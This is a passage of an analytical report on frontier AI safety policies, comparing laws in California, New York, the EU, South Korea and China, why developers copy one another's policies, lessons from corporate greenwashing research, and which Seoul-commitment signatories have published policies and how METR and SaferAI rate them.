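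China has no general AI law, but its 2023 interim measures apply to any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A ten-person chatbot startup in Shenzhen can therefore have more to do before launch than one of the same size in San Francisco. But much of this work concerns illegal content and personal data, and the measures do not require a company to publish a frontier safety policy.

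| Rule | Whom it covers | What happens to the safety policy | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, full duty | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million revenue | Company publishes and follows it | $1 million per violation |
| California, basic duty | Over 10²⁶ operations, lower revenue | No policy needed, only a short report with each model | None under SB 53 |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Company publishes and follows it | $1 million, then $3 million |
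| EU AI Act and Code | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Code signatory sends it to the AI Office and publishes a summary if necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ operations plus further conditions | Company reports risk management to the ministry | 30 million won |
| China, 2023 measures | Generative AI services open to the public, any size | No policy needed, but many services need an assessment and registration | Set by other laws |

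A rough calculation suggests that most small developers are far below these thresholds. If a developer rents advanced AI chips for $2 an hour each and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each one, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Reaching the EU threshold would then cost about $14 million, and reaching the American and Korean one about $139 million. Magic's $4 million training run would come to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 29% of the EU threshold and 3% of California's. That run would fall under the EU presumption only if Magic paid less than a third of the assumed price for computing.

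These prices are assumptions, and they will fall. A well-funded startup could soon cross the EU's computing threshold, and could cross California's with far less than $500 million in revenue. California would then require the short report from it, but not a safety framework. Startups that only adapt other companies' models are further from these thresholds. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required computing power, so on a plain reading, lightly adapting a very large model does not make a company one. For most small developers, publishing a safety policy remains voluntary.

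### Laws that copy company policies

The timing is evidence against the idea that the law made companies write these policies. All twelve companies in METR's comparison had published their policies by March 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August, and Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September.

Lawmakers appear to have copied the companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish the framework in some form. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In California, for example, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut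 a model down completely and to undergo yearly audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists both requirements among those missing from its successor, SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do.

US states have copied one another too. New York's original bill differed from California's on definitions, duties and penalties. New York amended its act in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to *The new frontier* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) believes California, New York and Illinois coordinated intentionally, and notes that a draft federal bill builds on their approach.

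Law could still put pressure on companies outside its scope. Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) studied personnel practices in 52 American organisations. It found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate, which led more organisations to adopt formal grievance procedures for non-union employees. SB 53 might similarly lead people to expect a safety framework from any serious AI company, including those well below its thresholds. If so, small developers that published no frameworks in 2025 should begin publishing them in 2026 and 2027, even if their legal duties do not change.

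### Copying under uncertainty

A company choosing a capability threshold has almost no results to go by. No developer can show, for example, that halting at 50% on a coding benchmark is safer than halting at 60%. Copying a respected competitor is therefore reasonable, but what companies copy depends on what they can see.

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, a study by Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner of how firms chose investment banks to advise on acquisitions, found three kinds of imitation. Firms copied common choices, the choices of firms with certain traits, such as size, and choices that had turned out well, though they copied this last kind only when the outcomes were very visible. Uncertainty made firms more likely to copy common choices and, to some extent, those of firms with particular traits, but not successful ones.

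Choosing a bank for an acquisition is very different from writing a safety policy, but the outcome of a safety policy is even harder to see than that of an acquisition. If the same pattern holds, developers will copy clauses because they are common or because Anthropic or Google uses them, and weak clauses will spread as easily as good ones. One example may be the promise to update the policy, which all twelve companies make and which commits them to very little.

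Language models could be a newer cause of similar policies. *Technohybridism* (2026) suggests that organisations using the same few models may start from similar wording, before any of the three pressures acts on it. It also cites findings that smaller and younger firms used language models more in writing job advertisements. Small developers may well draft policies the same way, in which case two companies could publish matching paragraphs without either having read the other's policy.

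### Shared advisers, staff and investors

Normative pressure depends on people who carry the same standards from one organisation to another. METR and SaferAI do this as advisers and assessors. The summits brought government officials and developers from several countries together around one list of duties. Staff also move between the organisations that write rules and those that follow them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, documents these moves unusually clearly in its notes on contributors. Two members of the writing group have moved: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. People who move in this way could spread a shared idea of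 what a framework should contain, but the notes do not show that anyone changed a company's policy, and all three people moved to American organisations.

Lawyers' compliance advice also pushes developers toward similar policies. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) recommends that companies align their frameworks with published standards from the US government's standards agency or the International Organization for Standardization, and predicts that those that start early will have a competitive advantage. SB 53 gives this advice some legal weight, because a framework must describe how the company incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Requiring companies to consider what the rest of the industry does will probably make their policies more alike, even if the law leaves the content to them.

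Investors have made some broad, mild demands of startups. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, an American non-profit, published voluntary commitments on responsible AI for startups and their investors, and more than 35 venture capital firms signed. The commitments cover topics such as transparency, risk forecasting and testing, but not capability thresholds or halting conditions, so a startup could satisfy these investors without a frontier safety policy. Business customers are more immediately concerned with data protection and reliability than with biological weapons, which may be why Cohere's policy focuses on risks to business users.

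### Copying because it is cheap

Firms may also copy safety policies simply because the text is good and writing a new one takes a lot of work. Tolbert and Zucker take this possibility seriously and criticise colleagues who treat social influence as the opposite of rational choice. They point out that inventing a structure uses up resources, but so does adopting one that does not suit the organisation's work. A sensible manager therefore lets similar organisations make the early mistakes before deciding whether to follow. The more organisations have adopted a structure, the stronger the evidence that it is at least tolerable.

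Saving effort is a persuasive explanation for why a startup would copy an existing policy. A team of thirty engineers is unlikely to improve on METR's list of biological hazards and has better uses for its time. But copying to gain legitimacy produces the same headings, so a reader cannot tell the two motives apart from a policy's structure.

Policies copied to save effort probably differ from those copied for appearance in the details that take work to adapt. A company that copies to save effort still wants a policy it can use, so it is likely to change thresholds to suit its own models, name its own staff, drop clauses that do not apply, and update the policy when the source improves. A company that copies for appearance has less reason to do any of this. It might keep a clause about securing a data centre it does not own, or leave an outdated threshold in place for years. Some companies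 will do both, adapting the parts their engineers use and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Predictions and known dates

Companies' first policies cluster strongly just before the Seoul pledge's deadline, the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, as would be expected if the pledge pushed companies to publish.

| Period | Companies publishing a first policy |
|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
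| January to May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| June to December 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| January to March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI |
| April to December 2025 | None of the other Seoul signatories |

At least six of the seven policies from early 2025 appeared in February. Nine signatories published policies between June 2024 and December 2025, an average of about one every two months. The summit deadline clearly affected the timing. It may also have led some companies to write policies they otherwise wouldn't have, but it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which companies did so and which were already preparing a policy and waited for the summit to publish it.

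The two-stage account predicts that the ability of a company's models should matter less over time for whether it has a policy. The evidence fits this prediction reasonably well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had an obvious reason to think about severe risks when they published their policies, because they were building some of the most capable models in the world. By February 2025, Cohere and G42 had policies even though their models trailed the leaders, while DeepSeek had just released R1, a much stronger model, and had no policy. Signing the Seoul commitments was a better predictor, since every company in the table signed them. The companies resemble the cities whose states required civil service rules, except that eight of the twenty signatories still had no policy in December 2025 and were not fined.

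Although the pledge had the same wording for every company, nine of the eleven American signatories had published a safety policy by December 2025, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. If twelve of the twenty signatories were picked at random, at least nine would be American about 4% of the time. Normative pressure could explain the difference, because American companies hire from the circle of people who developed the idea. Another possible explanation is that most of the strongest models were American, which gave those companies more reason to treat the pledge as applying to them. Twenty companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

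If shared advisers influence policies more than competitors do, a developer's policy should resemble its adviser's writing more than a competitor's policy. The passages compared so far do not support this. In those passages, G42's policy shared only an everyday phrase with the template of its adviser METR, while Magic's closely followed the policy of a competitor, Anthropic. A proper test would compare G42's whole policy with the writing of both its advisers and with the policies of Anthropic and Google. Even that test could miss advice on governance, which might leave no shared wording.

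If isomorphism is the main force, policies should become more alike over time. Naver's became less like Anthropic's in July 2026, when the company dropped a testing rule similar to Anthropic's. South Korea's AI Basic Act had taken effect six months earlier and may have changed what Naver thought it needed to write, though the act's strictest duties apply only to very large models. The change is easier to explain if Naver had borrowed the rule and then found that it did not suit a company that mainly runs consumer services. Naver might also have dropped the rule because it had never followed it and no longer wanted to promise it.

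## What greenwashing research found about policies and conduct

Outsiders cannot tell whether Naver ever followed the testing rule it dropped in July 2026. Companies' environmental promises are easier to check, because governments require many factories and power plants to report their emissions. Researchers can use those figures to see whether companies that signed a pledge went on to pollute less than companies that did not.

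### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In the 1980s a series of accidents damaged the reputation of American chemical companies. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, notes that trade associations have regulated their members in this way only in industries that people see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

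The codes specified which procedures companies should have but let them set their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety policies work in much the same way, since each developer chooses its own thresholds and usually judges its own compliance.

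To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used ten years of compulsory reports on toxic emissions, from 1987 to 1996. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. A pound of arsenic, for example, counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with similar ones:

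relative emissions = a plant's weighted emissions − the emissions expected for a plant of its size and type in that year

Companies with high relative emissions were more likely to be members in 1990. After that, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was small but statistically significant, at about a ninth of a standard deviation. For total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2.

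These results do not prove that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the negative effect on relative emissions was no longer distinguishable from zero. That test is weak, though, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. There is much stronger evidence that members did not improve faster than companies that had made no commitment.

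The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, a pledge can do some good even when its signatories ignore it, but readers would still be wrong to trust signatories more than other companies.

King and Lenox also argue that a shared code removes evidence about individual companies. Without one, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from its choices. Templates for AI safety policies could have the same effect, even if everyone who writes them wants the opposite.

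### Early and late joiners

A company's reasons for signing a voluntary agreement may depend on when it signs. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, tested this on Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000. Under this programme, American electric utilities agreed with the US Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, largely in the hope of avoiding new laws. Each utility set its own target, faced no penalty from the department for missing it, and could leave at any time.

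The study covers 132 large utilities that produced 61% of the country's electricity. Early joiners signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after more than a year of negotiating the rules. Late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and 1998. The table compares each group's emissions with those of the 49 utilities that never joined, after allowing for differences such as fuel and earlier spending on pollution controls. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

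| Group | Utilities | Effect on CO₂ (tons per megawatt-hour) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 62 | −0.49 | −0.84 to −0.13 |
| Late joiners | 21 | +0.19 | −0.24 to +0.63 |
| All participants | 83 | −0.06 | −0.35 to +0.24 |

Only the early joiners clearly did better than non-participants. The late group is small and its range is wide, so some late joiners may well have made real cuts.

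The direction of the early joiners' effect is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. The average US utility emitted 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996, and the model implies that it would have emitted 0.204 tons in 2000 if it had joined early, a fall of 70%. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a relative decrease of 14.1%, which matches the full effect divided by five years. A utility that relied on coal would have had to replace most of its plants to cut emissions that much so quickly.

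Late joiners had spent less on air pollution controls before the programme than either early joiners or utilities that never joined. They also had more to gain from being associated with the programme. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit organisation put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. By October 1996, the Department of Energy was announcing that participants had pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally. A utility that joined after that could share the credit without adding much to those cuts.

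Early joiners faced more outside pressure than late joiners. They were more likely to be the biggest electricity sellers in their states, to belong to the trade association, and to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. These findings complicate the usual account, in which early adopters have a practical need and late adopters follow the crowd. An early signature is therefore weak evidence that a company acted of its own accord, since it may reflect greater outside scrutiny. The Seoul commitments also have late joiners, but four companies are too few for a similar comparison.

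Hospitals offer a closer parallel to safety policy templates. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied how more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted total quality management, a system for finding and fixing faults in everyday work. Early adopters adapted the system to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy instead. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a similar result for ISO 9000, an international quality standard, in which the first companies to adopt it outperformed those that adopted it later under outside pressure.

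The hospital study supports the idea that adapted details are a good sign in a safety policy, but it looked at how hospitals ran their programmes, not how they worded them.

### Inspections, threats and past behaviour

Some companies do keep voluntary promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They found that organisations were more likely to follow through on a commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

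Close surveillance is a kind of pressure, but it probably affects a company's motives differently from the threat of a penalty. A manager who signs to escape a penalty has achieved that goal by signing. If the manager signs willingly, there are still other demands on staff time, and regular inspections keep the promise from being neglected. Inspections of competitors also assure a company that it is not the only one paying for compliance.

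Andrew King, of the Responsible Care study, puts more weight on threats. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. He also recommends impartial checks, often by third parties, and forums where members can change the rules. His advice is compatible with Short and Toffel's findings if the threat applies to the whole industry and does not force a particular company to sign on a particular day.

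American nuclear power shows that such a threat can work. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants. The institute was highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox summarise. It twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and one of those plants had to shut down. Nuclear power had few companies and little price competition, so the institute's success may be hard to repeat among AI developers who are racing one another.

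Short and Toffel found that organisations with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, which means that voluntary promises work worst where people most want them to work. Past compliance is therefore useful evidence of whether a company will keep its promises, but many AI startups are too young to have a record.

### Policy without practice, and practice without results

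The studies of Responsible Care and Climate Challenge measured emissions, so they show whether companies achieved a result but not whether they carried out their promises. A chemical company could have followed all 100 practices and still have released just as much arsenic.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy thoroughly, but the work has little connection to the policy's goal. They argue that means-ends decoupling has become more common as outside demands for audits and evaluations have grown. Organisations now find it harder to ignore their policies, so they spend substantial sums on activities whose benefit nobody has shown.

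An AI developer would show policy-practice decoupling if it promised to test whether each new model would help with biological weapons and then released three models without running the tests. It would show means-ends decoupling if it ran the tests on schedule but used only English multiple-choice questions, while its users could get dangerous instructions by asking in Arabic over a long conversation. Its staff would have done everything the policy required, but the public would be no safer.

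An auditor with access to test logs and dates can catch a company that skipped its tests. The same auditor would find no fault with a company that ran every test but whose tests could not detect the danger, unless the audit also covered the quality of the tests. This second problem, means-ends decoupling, may be the more serious risk for a small developer using a template, because someone else chose the template's benchmarks. It may also be more forgivable, since even the largest laboratories do not know how well their tests predict real harm.

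### Selective disclosure

A company can also mislead people without breaking a promise or saying anything false, by publishing good news and leaving out bad news. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing roughly this way and use an economic model to work out when companies do it.

In their model, a company's activities may turn out well or badly for the environment, and outsiders do not know which results it has seen. The company can disclose everything, disclose only its successes, or stay silent. An activist group may audit it and punish it if it disclosed a success while hiding a failure. Companies with middling reputations are the most tempted to hide things, because a company that everyone expects to do badly loses little by admitting a failure, and one that everyone admires gains little by announcing another success.

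In this model, a company can avoid the audit by revealing either all of its results or none of them. Punishing partial disclosure more harshly can therefore, under some conditions, lead more companies to reveal nothing. The same risk is plausible for AI safety policies, because a developer with a weak policy can avoid criticism of its clauses by not publishing it. Researchers who grade only published policies could make publishing nothing more attractive to companies that are still undecided.

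In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) measured selective disclosure as the gap between the share of relevant environmental indicators a company reports and the share of its environmental damage those indicators represent. If a company reports eight of ten indicators, but those eight account for only 30% of its damage, it appears more open than it is by 50 percentage points. A company that reported only its two most harmful indicators would look secretive by the first measure but might do well by the second.

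The study measured selective disclosure at 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. The more environmentally damaging companies were less selective about what they disclosed, apparently because they knew people were watching them. This was especially true in countries where they faced more scrutiny and were more exposed to global norms. Obscure companies had more room to choose what to show. That is a reason to read a little-known AI developer's safety claims at least as carefully as a famous one's.

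An AI developer could do the same by publishing its models' scores for politeness, bias and refusing rude requests while leaving out its tests for cyberattacks. Readers can easily count the missing subjects, but weighting them by the harm they could cause is much harder. Marquis and colleagues had estimates of the damage from each type of pollution, and nobody has comparable figures for severe AI risks.

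### How researchers measure vague promises

Companies write far more about the environment than researchers can read, so some researchers now use language models to sort the text. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, analysed more than 14,000 annual reports from large listed companies between 2010 and 2020. They trained a model to find paragraphs about climate, pick out those that contain commitments, and judge whether each commitment is specific. Their measure of cheap talk is then:

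cheap talk = (paragraphs with vague climate commitments) ÷ (all paragraphs with climate commitments)

A promise to cut a factory's emissions by 40% by 2030 would count as specific, while a promise to "reduce our footprint over time" would count as vague. By the same standard, Magic's LiveCodeBench promise is specific and Naver's promise of continuous updates is vague.

Companies with more cheap talk later had faster emissions growth and more negative news coverage. Cheap talk was more common among companies that supported voluntary climate disclosure initiatives and less common among those that investors had targeted over their emissions. These are correlations, and a company that expects its emissions to rise has a reason to avoid exact promises. Vague wording can still help predict a company's conduct, even if it doesn't cause that conduct.

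Counting words tells a reader much less than judging how specific they are. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. Mentions of "safe" and related words rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, though the rise may partly reflect longer or more frequent articles. The counts show that OpenAI preferred to talk about safety rather than ethics, but they don't distinguish a slogan from a dated promise to run a test.

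### Chinese companies that overstate their use of AI

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to claims about AI in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, which studied companies listed on China's domestic stock markets between 2015 and 2024. "AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a company develops or uses. The study covers these claims about capability but does not cover safety promises.

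The measure of AI washing compares the number of AI-related words in a company's annual report for each year before 2021 with the number predicted from its AI patents, finances and industry. A company that on average used more words than predicted counted as an AI washer. Companies that ranked high in one year usually ranked high in the next.

Companies seem to have benefited from exaggerating. Before 2021, the AI washers' average cost of debt was about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower than other companies'. Companies with more excess talk were also more likely to receive government innovation subsidies, and they were more likely to violate regulations later. Regulators' inquiries rose only after a two-year delay.

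In 2021 China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority. It added no new punishment for exaggeration, but it gave lenders a reason to look more closely at what companies were doing with AI. The AI washers then lost much of their advantage in the cost of debt, though they still paid 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points less than companies that had not exaggerated. After allowing for other differences, Xu and colleagues estimate that the AI washers' borrowing costs rose by 0.125 to 0.193 points relative to other companies'. For a company with a billion yuan in liabilities, the lower figure comes to 1.25 million yuan a year.

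Because the measure compares companies with an average, some will always score above it, even in a year when every company is honest. A company that buys AI tools from a supplier, or keeps its methods secret, may use AI heavily and have no patents. The two groups' debt costs had also begun to converge in the year before the plan. The links with subsidies and later violations make it more likely that the measure captures some deception, but they do not show that any particular company on the list deceived anyone.

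The case is still relevant to AI safety policies because the correction did not depend on regulators punishing the companies. Lenders could check the companies' patents and eventually had a reason to do so. A lender to an AI developer has less reason to check whether the developer tested for biological risks, since a skipped test rarely affects next year's loan payments.

### Whether empty talk can become binding

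Most of this research treats a gap between words and deeds as a failure. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) disagree in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (CSR is corporate social responsibility). They argue that organisations partly discover what they want to be by describing it, and that a company allowed to announce only what it has already achieved would have little reason to aim higher. Once a company states an ideal publicly, employees can quote it to their managers and critics to the press.

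A safety policy could work this way inside a small developer. An engineer who wants to delay a release is in a stronger position if the company has already promised to run a test first, even if the chief executive signed the promise mainly to please a government. But Christensen and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and a company can also use a statement of its ideals to put off acting on them.

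*The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes how a ceremonial policy came to be enforced at an urban elementary school in the United States, which Hallett observed for two years. The school had long accepted the idea of accountability while leaving teachers free to run their classrooms as they liked. A new principal then began to enforce accountability, a process Hallett calls recoupling, and teachers described the result as "turmoil". The policy eventually mattered, but only because someone with authority believed in it and enforced it. The study covers one school, so it does not show how often this happens.

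Responsible Care also changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry answered King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. The original promise gave critics something to measure the companies against, so the episode supports the argument for aspirational talk. But the change came more than a decade after the promise, and only after outsiders had used government data to show that members were not improving faster than other companies. Third-party verification also shows only that a company follows its management system, not that the system reduces emissions.

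The larger studies give less support to the idea that companies follow through on their policies, apart from Short and Toffel's finding that close surveillance makes follow-through more likely. A policy adopted for show can still constrain a company, but this seems to require someone outside the company who has evidence, or someone powerful inside it.

### Emissions are easier to measure than AI risks

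Several of these findings probably apply to AI developers, but the methods behind them are much harder to reuse. King and Lenox used emissions reports that cover more than 95% of the chemical industry's production, and they note that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible".

They also decided against judging companies by their accidents, because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of how well a company manages its plants. The problem is worse for severe AI harms. Suppose one developer's safeguards cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, while another developer has the same policy but ignores it. The chance of a clean record after ten years is 95% for the careful developer and 90% for the careless one. A decade without a disaster would therefore barely help anyone tell them apart, even though the careless developer is twice as likely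 to cause one in any given year.

The small number of AI companies would also make a similar study difficult. King and Lenox could compare about 1,500 chemical companies, including hundreds of similar ones that had never joined Responsible Care. Only twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and they vary widely in size, from the startup Magic to Microsoft.

Means-ends decoupling is very hard to detect in AI safety, because detecting it requires some measure of the risk that the policy is supposed to reduce. Policy-practice decoupling is easier to detect, because one can check whether a promised test has a date and a result, and whether a promised report has appeared.

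## What the published policies commit to, and which developers have none

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety policy by February 2025, and anyone can check whether they did. In December 2025, METR listed policies from twelve of the twenty signatories, and the other eight were ten months late.

| Signatory | Home country | What it had published | Latest evidence |
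|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | China | No policy | December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | United States | No policy | December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | No policy | December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | No policy | June 2026 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | No policy | December 2025 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | No policy | June 2026 |
| IBM | United States | A summary of its existing AI governance | December 2025 |
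| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | A safety framework for on-device AI | December 2025 |

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. Counting their documents would bring the total to fourteen, but IBM's is not a plan for managing severe risks, and Samsung's covers AI that runs on the user's own device.

The June 2026 dates come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also reports that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a policy, and that eight of the twenty signatories overall have not. The figure of eight appears to come from METR's December list rather than a new count. If MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute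 published a policy in 2026, neither source would necessarily show it. Naver still has a published policy, because it replaced its earlier one in July 2026 rather than withdrawing it.

### Why some developers have published nothing

Among eleven well-known small or non-Western developers, only Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42 have a published policy on record. Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have none. Comparisons of published policies therefore leave out most of the group, and it is misleading to describe all eleven as having copied the same text.

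01.AI may have the excuse that its models are not yet at the frontier. That excuse is weak for Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% in August 2026 on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also has substantial resources for a startup. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models.

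A better explanation for the Chinese companies is their domestic audience. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all signed a set of Chinese safety commitments that an industry group updated in July 2025. Five more companies signed the new version, which calls for signatories to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Signatories also promise to define realistic baselines for safety risk, which sound much like capability thresholds, but Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published any.

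Mistral needs a different explanation because it is French and has signed the EU Code of Practice. If the Code's safety chapter applies to its models, Mistral may have given the EU's AI Office a policy that the public cannot read. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers are less generous and criticise Mistral's leaders for consistently playing down severe risks.

A count of published policies can miss unpublished safety work. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but has not disclosed the evaluations. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. A missing policy shows that a company has not made itself accountable to outsiders, but it is much weaker evidence about whether its engineers do safety work.

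### Nine elements, present or absent

METR's comparison lists which of nine common elements are in each of the twelve companies' published policies. This table shows Anthropic and the four small or non-Western publishers.

| Element | Anthropic | G42 | Magic | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Security for model weights | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
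| Safeguards at deployment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Conditions for halting development | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Elicitation of full capabilities | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Timing of evaluations | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Policy updates | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
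| Total | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

G42 has a perfect score, as do Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which together make up half of the twelve companies. Three of the nine elements appear in every policy, so they don't distinguish between the companies.

The table makes gaps easy to find. It shows, for example, that Cohere has not said when it would stop a release. But a "yes" can mean anything from a sentence to several pages. Anthropic and G42 both have capability thresholds, but Anthropic's covered three areas of danger (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and automated AI research), while G42's cover only biological threats and cyberattacks. G42 could build a model that automates AI research without reaching any threshold in its policy.

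Even a precise threshold may have no effect. METR gives xAI a "yes" for its numerical thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

A company could fill in METR's pre-frontier template with the vaguest possible entries and still be credited with most of the nine elements. METR does not present its table as a ranking, and it says that listing a policy is not an endorsement. The table also describes older texts, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. It lists Naver as specifying when to run evaluations, but Naver dropped that rule in July 2026 and would probably have four elements today.

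### Scores from 8% to 34%

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave every policy a percentage on each of 65 weighted criteria, to try to measure how much it contains and not only whether a topic comes up. In an earlier round of SaferAI ratings, 0% meant that a company did not mention a practice and 100% meant that its measures were exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

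Many criteria concern a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous a model has become, paired with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. For example, a policy might say that if a model scores above 60% on a virology test, its filters must block 99% of attempts to get dangerous answers. Magic's 50% on LiveCodeBench would serve as a key risk indicator, but it has no matching control indicator, because reaching that score commits Magic to developing tests and plans rather than to a measured level of protection.

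Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. Magic, Naver and G42, which SaferAI had advised, scored in between. All six companies with a perfect total in METR's table scored 34% or less here.

Cohere scored 8% on criteria drawn from industries that manage catastrophes. Its document is mainly about risks to its business users and leaves most questions about severe risks unanswered. The score doesn't measure how dangerous Cohere's models are, and they are probably less dangerous than Anthropic's, which are far more capable.

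The scores fall into four areas. The "ceiling" combines the best existing practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 11 |

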